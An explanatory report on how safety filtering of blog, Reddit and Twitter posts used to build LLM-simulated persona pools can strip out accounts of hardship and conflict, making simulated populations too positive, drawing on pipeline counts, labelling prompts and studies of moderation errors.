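# How Safety Filtering of Source Text Makes Simulated Populations Too Positive

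## Simulated populations and the text behind them

In social simulation with large language models, researchers have the models play many different people to predict how a real population would answer, behave or interact. Each simulated person starts as a persona, a short description that includes details such as age, job, town, habits and worries. Researchers give a language model this description and instruct it to act as that person. The full set of personas is called the persona pool, and the model that plays them is called the response model.

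Many persona pools come from blogs, Reddit posts and tweets. Researchers usually first delete posts with labels such as violent, hateful, sexual or invasive of privacy. This can also remove accounts of personal hardship and of conflict between people, so the simulated population may look happier and more peaceful than the people it represents.

The method has spread quickly. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a simulation of how Canadian adults would judge their country's AI strategy, lists earlier work on vaccine hesitancy, team formation at a job fair, and universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 simulated people. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) distinguishes simulations in which the characters interact with each other from those in which they stand in for the participants of a poll, survey or experiment. The second kind is easier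 to check because real answers to the same questions often exist.

A small invented example shows how such a check works. A researcher wants to know how many adults in a city skipped a meal last year because they could not afford one. She takes 1,000 personas and prompts the response model 1,000 times, each time with one description and the question. Seventy personas answer yes and 930 answer no. A real survey of the city finds 12% yes and 88% no. One common measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

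$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.07-0.12| + |0.93-0.88|\right) = 0.05$$

This means 5% of the simulated answers would have to change for the two distributions to agree. Real results are about this size. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a distance of 0.0608 on opinion surveys for a system that runs on a laptop, and 0.0607 for the much larger Claude Opus 5.5.

Accuracy for single individuals is a harder test. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used two-hour voice interviews to build over 1,000 simulations, each of one real American. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which measured how consistent their own answers were. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations reproduced people's answers 85%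 as accurately as the people reproduced their own, according to the summary in *Conditional Endorsement*. Interviewing each person for two hours is a lot of work, though, and populations as large as the 500 million personas described in *S$^2$-MAS* (2026) need a source that takes less work per person.

### Where the simulated people come from

*MetaPersona* (2026) points out that if the personas misrepresent the target population, careful prompting during the simulation will not restore what is missing. Apart from interviews, researchers have three main sources of personas.

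A language model can invent the personas. Typically a researcher draws attributes such as age, income and region from census tables, asks a model to write a free-form biography, or does both. This costs little money and doesn't expose anyone's private writing. But *MetaPersona* collects evidence that such personas understate the differences within a group, exaggerate the links between traits and drift towards stereotypes. If an invented population is too cheerful, the cause lies in the models that wrote and played the personas, because invented personas have no source posts for a harm filter (the step that deletes source text labelled harmful) to remove.

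Personas can instead be built from real users' posts. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) started with a public collection of 681,000 blog posts. They cleaned and filtered the posts, combined each blogger's remaining entries into one document, and had a language model write a third-person portrait of at most 100 words from it. One portrait in the paper's prompts describes a young woman who works several jobs, including ones at a gym and a cleaner's, and enjoys good food and sunny days but writes in a "slightly moody tone".

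Personas based on real text seem to resemble real people more closely than personas invented by a model. Hu and colleagues gave several persona pools three psychological questionnaires that they had not used to build their own pool, and compared the answers with those of real people. Averaged over four distance measures, the error was 0.2391 for their blog-based personas before any reweighting, and 0.4407 for personas generated by GPT-4o. This is a good reason to mine posts, and the filter's side effects have to be weighed against it.

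The prompt for the writing step limits the model to traits that the posts explicitly support. This is a sensible guard against invention, but it also means that the model is not allowed to restore what an earlier step deleted. If that step removed a blogger's only posts about an illness, the persona will not have the illness.

The third source is a model trained further on such posts. In *HumanLLM*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected text from Reddit, Twitter, Blogger and Amazon reviews, and used a language model to turn it into profiles, scenes, and questions about a given user's next action, feelings or motives. They based this scheme on psychologist Kurt Lewin's formula $B = f(P, E)$, in which behaviour depends on the person and the environment. They then trained several openly available models on the resulting set of about 1.2 million examples.

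In this third case, a harm filter affects what the response model learns about how people in general behave, as well as the description of any one person. The effect is probably diluted, because the models were originally trained on a great deal of unhappy human writing, and Lei and colleagues blend each newly trained model with its original version to preserve general abilities. The two projects are not independent evidence of common practice, because they share several authors and the same 681,000 blog posts, and both delete the posts that a language model labels harmful.

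### What "too positive" means

In this report, adversity means hardship in a person's life, such as abuse, assault, illness, bereavement, addiction or poverty. Social tension means hostility and conflict between people or groups, including harassment and prejudice. A simulated population has a positivity bias if it shows less adversity, social tension or negative feeling than the real population it represents.

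Adversity and sadness don't always occur together in a persona. One of the example personas that Hu and colleagues print is a marketing professional in Chicago who is "optimistic despite student debt". A pool could contain the right number of indebted, bereaved and sick people and still be too positive if all of them were coping this well. A pool could also contain gloomy people to whom nothing bad has happened. Checking for both adversity and sadness therefore requires separate questions, such as one about skipped meals and one about mood.

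Positivity bias also has a direction, which the usual accuracy scores lack. In the example of the skipped meals, 170 personas answering yes would have given exactly the same distance of 0.05 as the 70 who did, although that population would be too poor instead of too comfortable. The same holds for the main measure in Hu and colleagues, which compares people and personas on each of $N$ personality traits:

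$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\int \left|F_{P_t}(x)-F_{Q_t}(x)\right|dx$$

Here $F_{P_t}(x)$ is the share of real people who score $x$ or lower on trait $t$, and $F_{Q_t}(x)$ is the share of personas who do. The absolute value bars discard the sign of the difference, so a high score is not evidence of a positivity bias, although a low score limits how large the bias on those traits can be. Finding the bias requires checking the signed difference on questions about hardship, conflict and mood.

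Whether a simulated population is too positive can depend on whether it is compared with the source text before filtering, the online population the text comes from, or the real population as measured by surveys. As an invented example, suppose that 15% of the bloggers in a collection wrote about going hungry, that 10% of all internet users went hungry, and that a survey puts the figure for all adults at 12%. If 11% of the personas have gone hungry after filtering, the simulated population is too positive compared with the blogs, slightly too negative compared with internet users, and almost right compared with all adults. Real figures may not agree any better, because people do not blog about their troubles in proportion to how often they have them.

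The unfiltered source text is the right comparison for measuring what the harm filter does, because everything else stays the same. Judging whether a simulation can inform a policy requires comparing it with the real population. A filter could make a simulation differ from the unfiltered text without making it a worse match for the real population, and could even improve that match by luck.

Researchers often settle for the online population without saying so. Hu and colleagues choose personas whose answers to a personality inventory match about a million human responses from more than 200 countries and regions, and they call the result population-aligned. They acknowledge that both the blogs and the reference data come from people with internet access, so rural, elderly and poor people may be missing from both. Two other surveys in their evaluation come closer to the third standard. The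 US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Youth Risk Behavior Surveillance System covers topics including suicidality, drug use and exposure to violence among American high-school students. The World Values Survey measures how happy people in dozens of countries say they are. Surveys also miss some adversity, since respondents may hide abuse or addiction from an interviewer, but their errors don't depend on what people choose to post.

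Human language leans positive, so the neutral midpoint between positive and negative can't be the standard. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, took the most frequent words from 24 collections of text in 10 languages, covering books, news, social media, websites, subtitles and song lyrics. They paid native speakers to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), with 5 as neutral. Each word received 50 ratings, about five million in all. The median word scored above 5 in every collection, and the lean was nearly the same for common words as for rare ones. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011), in *Positivity of the English language*, had earlier found a clear positive lean in over 10,000 frequent English words.

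In 1969 the psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, that people everywhere tend to use positive words more often than negative ones. Later studies of isolated words and word stems had conflicting results. Dodds and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to word lists that experts had compiled without considering how often people use each word.

This finding concerns words rated in isolation. Dodds and colleagues state that particular texts need not skew positive, and long stretches of *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* fall below neutral on their scale. A surplus of pleasant words also does not mean that writers conceal their hardships. Because real people use more happy words than sad ones, a simulated population is too positive only if its surplus of happy words exceeds theirs.

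The word ratings offer a crude way to measure that excess. A text's happiness score is the average rating of its words, weighted by how often each occurs, and a researcher could compare the score of simulated people's writing with that of the unfiltered posts. The group that produced the ratings found that scores of this type from Twitter correlate strongly with Gallup's well-being polls across US states and cities. This correlation shows that the score ranks places sensibly, but not that its level is right, because the ranking could be correct even if people in every state wrote more cheerfully than they felt.

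### The original claim

Hu and colleagues built a simulated population with a pipeline that removes violence, harassment and privacy violations for safety and ethical reasons. In an appendix on limitations in the October 2025 version of their paper, they write that this filtering "may introduce a mild positivity bias" because personal adversity and social tension may be underrepresented. They call this a common trade-off between safety and realism. In a later version, they write more briefly that filtering harmful content "can also underrepresent adversity and social tension".

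A safety filter may delete a post about leaving a violent partner because the post mentions violence. If the filter keeps the same author's entries on gardening and work, the persona built from them will seem content. If it deletes so many posts that too few remain to build a persona, the author is dropped from the pool.

Still, this is the paper's caution about its own method, not a finding. The paper doesn't count the hardship accounts among the deleted posts or give a figure to support the word "mild". Its sensitivity analysis varies the size of the final pool and four settings that govern how the method selects and weights personas, but it doesn't vary the harm filter. The paper also reports scores for a version of its pool called "Raw", a label that may mislead readers. It means only that the personas have not yet been reweighted to match human answers. They come from posts that had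 already passed the filter, so the difference between "Raw" and the finished pool doesn't show what filtering did.

A direct test would require two pools from the same blogs, one with the harm filter and one without, and the same response model answering the same questions about hardship, conflict and mood for both. Reading a sample of the deleted posts would show whether they include accounts of adversity, but only the paired simulation would show whether the absence of those accounts changes the answers. Hu and colleagues did neither, and nobody else appears to have published the paired comparison.

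## How harmful text is removed before personas are written

Nobody has published a paired comparison, so the evidence about the harm filter has to come from the pipeline's instructions for the labelling model, the number of posts left after each step, and the final personas. Lei and colleagues designed the pipeline to produce their training data, the Cognitive Genome Dataset. Hu and colleagues reused the dataset's Reddit, Twitter and blog portions for their persona pool. The two papers describe the same steps with small differences, some of which matter for accounts of hardship.

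### From posts to personas

The source text is 681,000 blog posts, 88.1 million tweets, and 47.2 million Reddit submissions from 50 of the site's forums, on subjects such as lifestyle, identity, health and culture. Simple rules remove most of it before a language model processes any of it. A Reddit post must have at least 300 characters, two comments and a score of 2, based on other users' votes. The rules also exclude posts by bots, moderators and deleted accounts. Tweets must also have at least 300 characters, and the rules exclude retweets and advertising. Blog posts must contain a first-person pronoun and reach a minimum length, which Lei and colleagues give as 300 characters and Hu and colleagues as 30 tokens (words or parts of words).

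These rules don't target harmful text, but they can still affect how much hardship and conflict remains. They remove posts about abuse from temporary accounts that were later deleted. They also remove hostile posts that other users voted down, even though these may be good records of social tension. The rules for blogs, on the other hand, favour personal stories over other kinds of text. These changes would occur without a harm filter, so they shouldn't be counted as part of the filter's effect.

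Next, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model that Meta released in 2024, cleans each remaining text. Its prompt requires it to delete web addresses, formatting codes, hashtags and decorative symbols, and forbids paraphrasing. The model could still tone down an unpleasant story, but the available check suggests that this is rare. Four annotators compared 210 original posts with their cleaned versions for Hu and colleagues and rated 207 of the versions faithful.

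According to Lei and colleagues, the model also replaces private details such as home addresses and ID numbers with made-up ones, but the rewriting prompt in Hu and colleagues includes no instruction to do this. If the details were replaced, the harm filter may still have removed posts that no longer exposed anybody, because the labelling model could mistake a made-up address for a real one and label the post a privacy violation.

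The same Llama model then labels each cleaned text for quality and harmlessness. A high-quality post records detailed events in someone's life, describes social behaviour, or reveals what the author thinks or feels. A medium-quality post touches on these only briefly, and a low-quality post is an advertisement, a job listing, a piece of fiction or something else that is no use for studying people. The harmlessness label is a yes or no. The pipeline keeps only posts that are both high-quality and harmless.

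After labelling, the pipeline groups the remaining posts by author. Hu and colleagues drop authors with fewer than six posts left. They prompt the Llama model to write a persona for each remaining author based on the author's salient events or thoughts, and suggest covering demographics, personality, values, interests and emotional tone. The persona is limited to 100 words, so a serious illness has to share that space with details such as a job, a marriage and a hobby. If the posts don't support a good portrait, the model returns "NULL" instead.

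Finally, a critic model, which Lei and colleagues identify as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, scores each persona from 1 to 10 on how faithful it is to the posts, how much of the important material it covers, how concise and relevant it is, and how good it is overall. A persona stays in the pool if its overall score is above 8 and every other score is above 7.

The critic scores coverage against the posts left after harm filtering, so it can't detect what the filter removed. The human check of this step has the same limitation. Annotators found 208 of 210 personas faithful to the posts behind them, which is good evidence that the model rarely invents things, but doesn't show that the posts fully represented their authors.

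### What the counts show

Hu and colleagues report how much text or how many personas remained at each stage:

| Stage | Reddit | Twitter | Blogs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw texts | 47,200,000 | 88,100,000 | 681,000 | 135,981,000 |
| Texts after rules and rewriting | 4,000,000 | 1,700,000 | 500,000 | 6,200,000 |
| Texts after both labels | 2,800,000 | 673,000 | 368,000 | 3,841,000 |
| Personas written | 102,861 | 75,243 | 41,607 | 219,711 |
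| Personas kept by the critic | 75,661 | 54,010 | 30,738 | 160,409 |

Filtering removes over 95% of the raw texts before they reach the labelling model. The losses are greatest on Twitter, where only about 2% of tweets remain, compared with 73% of blog posts. The length rule probably explains much of this, since an ordinary tweet can have at most 280 characters. Some bloggers must have supplied more than one persona, since the finished pool contains 30,738 blog personas but the blog collection has just over 19,000 authors.

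The labelling step removes 30.0% of the cleaned Reddit posts, 26.4% of the blog posts and 60.4% of the tweets, or about 2.36 million texts in all. These percentages are not the harm filter's share, because they combine the two labels. Suppose that a share $q$ of the posts from one source falls short of high quality, a share $h$ is harmful according to the label, and a share $b$ is both. The share that the step removes is then

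$$r = q + h - b$$

and the share that the harm filter alone removes, meaning posts that would otherwise have stayed, is

$$h - b = r - q.$$

The papers give $r$ but not $q$, so the published figures don't show how much the harm filter alone removed. For the blogs, $r$ is 0.264. If 20% of the blog posts were not high quality, the harm filter alone removed 6.4% of all the cleaned posts, or 8% of the high-quality ones. If 26% were not high quality, the harm filter alone removed only 0.4% of all the cleaned posts.

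The total share of texts removed from each source is an upper limit on the share the labelling model marked as harmful. That limit is 26.4% for blog posts, 30.0% for Reddit posts and 60.4% for Twitter. The quality filter may well have removed most of the discarded tweets, because short texts often mention a person's life only in passing, which the prompt treats as medium quality. The high limit for Twitter is therefore not a sign that tweets are especially harmful.

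The posts that only the harm filter removes are personal writing that the model considered harmful, since a post must describe events in detail or reveal the author's feelings to pass the quality test. An advertisement for a pornographic website is also harmful under the prompt's definition, but it would fail the quality test anyway. Some of the posts removed only for harm will be sexual stories or boasts about fights, and some are likely to be accounts of adversity. Removing even a small percentage of posts this way could therefore considerably change how much hardship appears in the simulated population.

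The Llama model returned both labels for every post, so anyone with the pipeline's output could count the high-quality posts it marked as harmful and read a sample of them without running a new experiment.

Hu and colleagues tested two other steps by leaving them out. With Qwen2.5-72B as the response model, the average error on the personality inventory rose from 0.2215 to 0.3231 without the rewriting and to 0.2673 without the critic. A third run without the harm label would have been a natural addition, but it might have shown little because the inventory measures broad personality traits, not experiences such as being attacked or going hungry.

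### How the prompt defines harm

The labelling prompt describes each of the three quality levels at some length, but defines harmlessness in two sentences. A post is harmless if it has no "unethical or sensitive content such as violence, pornography, or privacy violations", and must be labelled not harmless if it has any.

This definition depends on what a post contains, regardless of the author's part in the events. If a robber, his victim, and a passer-by who called an ambulance each write a post about the same mugging, all three posts contain violence, so a literal reading of the definition gives them the same label. The robber's post might deserve deletion because it boasts about a crime. Deleting the other two removes one person's account of adversity and another's account of helping a stranger, although neither post encourages harm.

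The definition does not distinguish between degrees of severity, and the model gives one answer for the whole post. A long entry about a family Christmas that mentions a slap between two brothers contains violence, just as a description of a massacre does. If the model answers no, the pipeline deletes the entire entry, including everything unrelated to the slap.

The words "sensitive" and "such as" leave the list open-ended. Miscarriage, suicidal thoughts, addiction and abortion are sensitive subjects in the everyday sense, but they aren't violence, pornography or privacy violations. Careful readers could disagree about whether a post on any of them is harmful. The prompt gives no examples to settle such cases, so the label depends on what the Llama model learned to classify as sensitive during training.

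The prompt is just as unclear about privacy. It doesn't specify whether a first name is enough for a violation, or whether it matters that the author is describing their own life. People who write about their troubles usually write about other people too, such as a boss who harassed them, a brother who drinks, or a mother with dementia. The pipeline also has other privacy protections, including a later check for personal details in the finished personas, so deleting whole posts for privacy reasons may not always be necessary.

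The two labels are also in tension. The prompt's stated purpose is to collect human behaviour and thoughts for social science, and its criteria favour posts that describe events and feelings in detail. The more openly someone writes about a bad experience, the more likely the post is to count as high-quality and to contain something sensitive.

A capable model doesn't have to read the definition this literally. It could infer from the stated purpose that the researchers want victims' accounts, and let them through. But the definition itself gives the model no reason to make an exception, and only tests on real posts can show how often harm classifiers get such accounts wrong. The model also returns only one of the two labels, without an explanation, so the output doesn't record whether a post was deleted for violence, sex, privacy or something else.

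The papers describe harmful content differently from the prompt. Lei and colleagues write that it includes "anything involving violence, pornography, or privacy violations", which is at least as broad as the prompt's description. Hu and colleagues give violence and privacy violations as examples in their main text. Their appendix adds hate speech, which the prompt doesn't mention, and leaves out pornography, which the prompt includes.

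These are probably just loose summaries, but they would mislead readers about how the filter treats social tension. Hate speech was not an explicit category. A post with a racist insult would be deleted only if the model considered it unethical or sensitive, and the prompt doesn't distinguish people who use the insult from people who report hearing it. The filter could therefore have kept some open hostility and deleted some complaints about it.

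### Hardship that gets through

The filter doesn't remove all adversity. Lei and colleagues print the persona of a 24-year-old married woman who works as a doula, supporting women during pregnancy and birth. She has a young daughter and has lost her father, a son and several pregnancies. Her mother has multiple sclerosis, and the woman herself has emotional and physical health problems. She is trying to decide whether to have more children.

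These 100 words describe about as much hardship as they could, as the prompt would lead one to expect. Bereavement, pregnancy loss and chronic illness involve no violence or pornography, and she can write about them without exposing anyone's private details. The model evidently didn't treat these subjects as too sensitive in her case, or at least left enough of her posts to reveal them. If the filter makes simulated people too positive, it probably does so unevenly, by removing more of the text about assault, domestic abuse and sexual violence than about illness and grief.

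The example also includes some mild conflict. In the scene that goes with the persona, other mothers annoy the woman. One seems more interested in being pregnant than in having another child, another barely notices her older children, and a third worries about what people will think of the baby she is adopting from abroad. The question is why their behaviour frustrates her so much.

Qwen-2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, answered by referring to her belief that children are a gift, and didn't mention her losses. The version of the same model that Lei and colleagues had trained on their dataset suggested that her experiences of "infertility and loss" may have contributed. In this case at least, training on filtered text made the model more likely to connect a person's feelings with past hardship, not less. (It also got a detail wrong, since the persona mentions lost pregnancies but not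 infertility.)

One persona can't show how common such people are in the dataset. The authors chose this example to demonstrate what their model can do, and a dramatic life makes a better demonstration than an ordinary one. The example shows that filtering doesn't remove everyone with serious troubles, but filtering could still remove almost any smaller share of them.

### The filtered posts as training data

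Lei and colleagues also used the text that remained after filtering with the two labels to train five HumanLLM models. The text consisted of about 5.5 million posts, tweets, blogs and Amazon reviews, of which 1.7 million were reviews. The models have between roughly 3 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

The training consists of six tasks. A model learns to expand a short persona into a longer profile, to reconstruct the plot of a scene from its characters and background, and to answer questions about what a person will do or feel. It also learns to imitate a user's writing, to comment on posts as that user would, and to pick the product the user bought. For the writing task, the model receives samples of someone's earlier writing and a new topic, and must produce what that person wrote about it. Every text it learns to produce has passed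 the harm filter. If a user wrote calmly about cooking and angrily about an attack, the model may practise only the calm writing.

The longer profiles run to 400 words, so they can include more hardship than the personas do. The dataset also contains separate stories about each user's most important experiences. The profiles and stories can include troubles that wouldn't fit within the personas' 100-word limit, but not troubles that were removed with the deleted posts.

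The tests of these models are unlikely to reveal such a gap. Lei and colleagues took their main test questions from the same filtered dataset and used answers from real user data as the correct ones. A model that poorly predicts how people respond to violence would lose few points, because the filter should have removed most violent scenes. Scores on two outside tests of social reasoning also improved, but those tests measure whether a model understands motives and beliefs, not how often it portrays people as victims.

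In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to complete texts from what they call the original raw corpora. It averaged 9.63% on the five main tasks, compared with 27.38% after training on the full dataset and 6.71% with no extra training. This comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, because the two training runs also used very different tasks. One model practised finishing half-complete texts, while the other practised answering questions, writing profiles and other tasks like those in the test. The result shows that the way the data is organised matters a great deal, but the effect of the harm label remains unknown.

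A researcher could have a HumanLLM model play the personas from Hu and colleagues. The filter would then affect both the personas and the response model, although blending in the original model in equal parts would reduce the effect on the response model. Hu and colleagues used general-purpose models in their main tests, so this double filtering doesn't affect their results.

### Filtering in other simulation corpora

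Other large collections of human text for simulation use different filtering rules. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined 62 public datasets into 21.4 million interactions to train models that imitate human behaviour. They deleted very short and duplicate conversations and filtered out "toxic or personally identifiable content". Their description of the data processing doesn't include the name of a filtering tool, a definition of toxicity or the number of deletions.

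Toxicity usually refers to rude or hostile language, whereas the Cognitive Genome prompt concerns subjects such as violence. If Zhou and colleagues mean toxicity in the usual sense, their filter would tend to keep a calm account of an assault and delete a shouting match, so it would affect social tension more than adversity. That would conflict with their aims, because they criticise current models as excessively agreeable and note that prompts alone don't get models to reproduce less desirable human behaviour.

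Their choice of sources works against this filtering. The collection includes several sets of online discussions titled *Conversations Gone Awry*, a set of tweets that gave unintended offence, and conversations in which one person emotionally supports another. These datasets focus on conflict and distress, so some of both should remain unless the toxicity filter is very strict. Even after harm filtering, such a collection can contain more conflict than an unfiltered sample of everyday chat.

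The 62 sources include the Cognitive Genome Dataset and AlignX, one of the persona collections that Hu and colleagues compared with their own. Any text that the Cognitive Genome Dataset's harm filter removed is also missing from that part of the larger collection, and the toxicity filter may have removed more. One team's decision about harmful text can therefore affect later models whose developers never saw the deleted posts.

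For *SocioVerse*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a much larger pool of about 10 million users and 71 million posts from X (formerly Twitter) and the Chinese platform Rednote. The main text describes removing advertising and bot-generated content, which they detect from how often an account posts and how similar its posts are. This rule is not directly related to hardship, but it could flag a person who posts about the same trouble every day.

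SocioVerse also represents simulated people differently, combining each user's posts with labels for 15 characteristics that classifiers infer from the user's data. The labels include income, employment and marital status, which can indicate poverty or perhaps widowhood. None covers illness, addiction or abuse, so a simulation that used only the labels would miss these even if filtering had removed none of the posts about them. Prose personas, like those in Hu and colleagues, can at least include such experiences when the posts mention them.

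SYNTHIA, a 2026 project by Rahimzadeh and colleagues, also generates personas from social media posts. Comparing the mood of the Cognitive Genome personas with that of personas from SYNTHIA or any of these other collections wouldn't isolate the effect of the harm filter. The collections also differ in their platforms, users and methods of turning posts into personas, and any of these differences could make one simulated population more cheerful than another.

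## Which accounts of hardship a harm label removes

Whether a post does harm depends on who is speaking, whom the words are aimed at, and why, but the labelling prompt used for the Cognitive Genome Dataset covers only what the post contains. Victims, witnesses and people who argue against abuse often need the same words as abusers, so a labeller that relies on topic and vocabulary will tend to confuse the two groups.

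### Four posts under one definition

Four invented posts show where the definition differs from common sense. The third column shows the result of applying the prompt's wording literally, not output from the Llama model that labelled the real posts.

| Post | Violent words | Literal reading | Does the author threaten or abuse anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He hit me again in March. I packed while he was at work, and my sister came to fetch us." | "hit" | Not harmless | No |
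| "I know which bus you take home. You'll be sorry you talked." | None | Not harmless, if a threat counts as violence | Yes |
| "Second stabbing by the station this year, and the street lights still don't work." | "stabbing" | Not harmless | No |
| "Dad died on Sunday after eight months in hospital. I keep putting out two cups." | None | Harmless, unless death is too "sensitive" | No |

A filter based on a list of violent words would keep the threat and delete the survivor's account. A language model should be better at catching the threat, because it can work out what the sentence implies. But the survivor's account and the news comment still count as harmful under the literal definition, even though neither writer has done anything wrong.

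Losing the news comment matters less for a persona pool, because it reveals little about its author's life and the quality filter would probably delete it anyway. The quality filter is meant to keep accounts like the survivor's, so only the harm label would remove that one. The account of bereavement would avoid the label on most readings of its definition, although its author may be just as unhappy as the survivor.

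### How moderation treats accounts of mistreatment

The closest evidence from real posts comes from research on content moderation. Lee's (2023) Stanford doctoral thesis, *Won't you be my neighbor?*, drew on millions of posts from neighbourhood-based social media. Some users disclosed racial discrimination, while others described bad experiences unrelated to race. Both algorithms and people censored the disclosures of discrimination more heavily than the other accounts.

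Both sets of posts were negative, so an unhappy tone alone can't explain why they were moderated differently. The difference must have come from the subject or the words people need to discuss it. Five moderation algorithms widely used on major platforms, including even the latest language models of the time, disproportionately flagged posts by people who described being targets of racism.

The human result is a reason not to treat people's judgements as the correct answers when testing a harm filter. Still, neighbours who flag a post have different aims from researchers who label data. The neighbours may want an awkward subject off the page, whereas a researcher could tell annotators to keep victims' accounts.

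Some accounts of racism never reach a persona pipeline. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) collects reports that Facebook and Nextdoor removed Black users' posts about their own experiences, and that some users keep such experiences private for fear of harassment. Switching off a research team's harm filter would not recover these accounts, so a comparison of filtered with unfiltered posts would miss the loss. Only a comparison with a survey of the real population could detect it.

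The distinction between use and mention, from the philosophy of language, helps to explain these errors. A person uses a phrase to make a claim or an insult, but mentions it to report or criticise what somebody else said. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether classifiers can tell the difference. It paired hateful or false statements with replies that opposed them, known as counterspeech. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by statement and reply averaged 3.44 words, so a system that matched phrases would find much the same thing in both.

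In a hate-speech test by Gligorić and colleagues, Google's Perspective toxicity score wrongly flagged 20.0% of the replies to hate. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 11.1% and GPT-4 8.9%, give or take 5 percentage points. GPT-4 also missed 20.0% of the hateful statements. When asked directly whether hateful language was being used or mentioned, GPT-4 did worse, mistaking 20.0% of the mentions for use.

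Across hate and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had confused use with mention, but only 4.5% of those it had judged correctly. This confusion may cause the wrong flags, as Gligorić and colleagues argue. Part of the link could also come from replies that are hard to understand, which would produce both errors.

Gligorić and colleagues list personal testimony among the kinds of writing that need to mention harmful language, but their error rates come from counterspeech. An expert's calm rebuttal of a stereotype is probably easier to recognise than a distressed account of an insult on a bus, which may have no quotation marks and no clear statement of disapproval.

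### Can a capable model tell testimony from abuse?

Good language models may avoid these failures of older systems by correctly identifying victims' accounts. A study by Gunturi and colleagues offers some support for this. They collected 2,000 posts containing racial microaggressions, which are subtle and often unintended slights, and 1,264 posts in which Black users recalled experiencing them. Black workshop participants checked the labels. A neural classifier trained for the task distinguished the two groups with 95.4% accuracy, compared with about 61% for always guessing the larger group.

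So the text contains enough information to separate most victims from most offenders. But the classifier's task was easier than a persona pipeline's, because every post belonged to one group or the other and the classifier had labelled examples of both. Both groups of posts dealt with appearance, criminality, ability, personality and sexual stereotypes. Both also often used the first person, so a rule that treats "I" as the sign of a victim would fail.

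A labeller can also have high overall accuracy and still remove much of the testimony about hardship. Suppose it reads 1,000 harmless posts, of which 20 are accounts of abuse, and wrongly flags 10 of those 20 and 10 of the other 980. It has labelled 98% of the posts correctly but removed half the accounts of abuse. Measuring this loss requires the error rate on victims' accounts alone, which can't be calculated from overall accuracy.

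Instructions help, as does training. Gligorić and colleagues significantly reduced the errors by explaining the difference between use and mention in their prompts. The Cognitive Genome labelling prompt has no such explanation.

Better comprehension won't necessarily solve the problem, however, because the prompt doesn't instruct the model to judge whether a post is abusive. A model could recognise that the woman in the first invented post is a victim and still delete the post because it contains violence. Tests of whether models can recognise hate speech don't show how the Llama model interpreted this instruction.

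More recent work suggests that language models still make both kinds of mistake. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested models under several definitions of unsafe text. Under one definition, at least one model flagged safe texts that mentioned sensitive words only mildly. Under another, models passed a text that blamed migration for social disorder and wished that groups had "stayed put", because it contained no open threat. These examples resemble the survivor's account and the quiet threat in the table above, but they were chosen to illustrate errors, so they don't show how common the errors are.

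The choice of labeller matters too. The Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania describes a study in which Neil Fasching and colleagues ran seven moderation systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people and found the systems inconsistent with one another. The systems included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, all of which newer models have since replaced. The sentences make claims about all or some members of a group, so they leave out the context that would identify a victim. If systems disagree even about these sentences, two research teams that filter the same blogs with different labellers may well lose different people's stories.

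This evidence doesn't establish an error rate for the persona pool. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct came out after both the counterspeech and the microaggression studies, and it is well behind the models available at the end of 2026. A current model with a clearer instruction might make few of these mistakes in future pools, but it would not restore the posts deleted from this one under the old instruction.

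### What audits of web filters add

Developers of language models were filtering web text long before researchers built persona pools, and several audits have checked whose text the filters remove. In an early audit, Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages filtered to remove text containing words on a blocklist. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reports that the audit linked this filtering to a drop in terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. Members of a group often need these terms to describe themselves, so a blocklist that includes them can remove ordinary writing along with insults.

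Stranisci and Hardmeier then tried seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each sample had about 103,000 documents and 128,000 mentions of people listed in a database built from Wikidata. They sorted these people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or post-colonial, and counted how many mentions each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
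|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |

Every harm filter removed mentions of one of the two groups of women at the highest rate. The gap is tiny for Perspective, but FastText removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men. Sexual material must explain part of the gap, because the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor. The audit also counts the people named in a text, most of them well known, and not the people who wrote it. These results therefore don't show that the filters were deleting women's accounts of abuse.

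The words these lists match are only loosely related to harm. The most frequent matches for the C4 list were sexual terms. The most frequent matches for Hatebase, a list of hate-speech vocabulary, included "slave", "blacks" and the phrase "married to". A filter using Hatebase could remove a woman's statement that she was married to a violent man because it contains the harmless phrase "married to".

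Classifiers also disagreed with each other. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. So if a team reports that it "removed toxic content" without naming its tool, readers learn little about what it removed.

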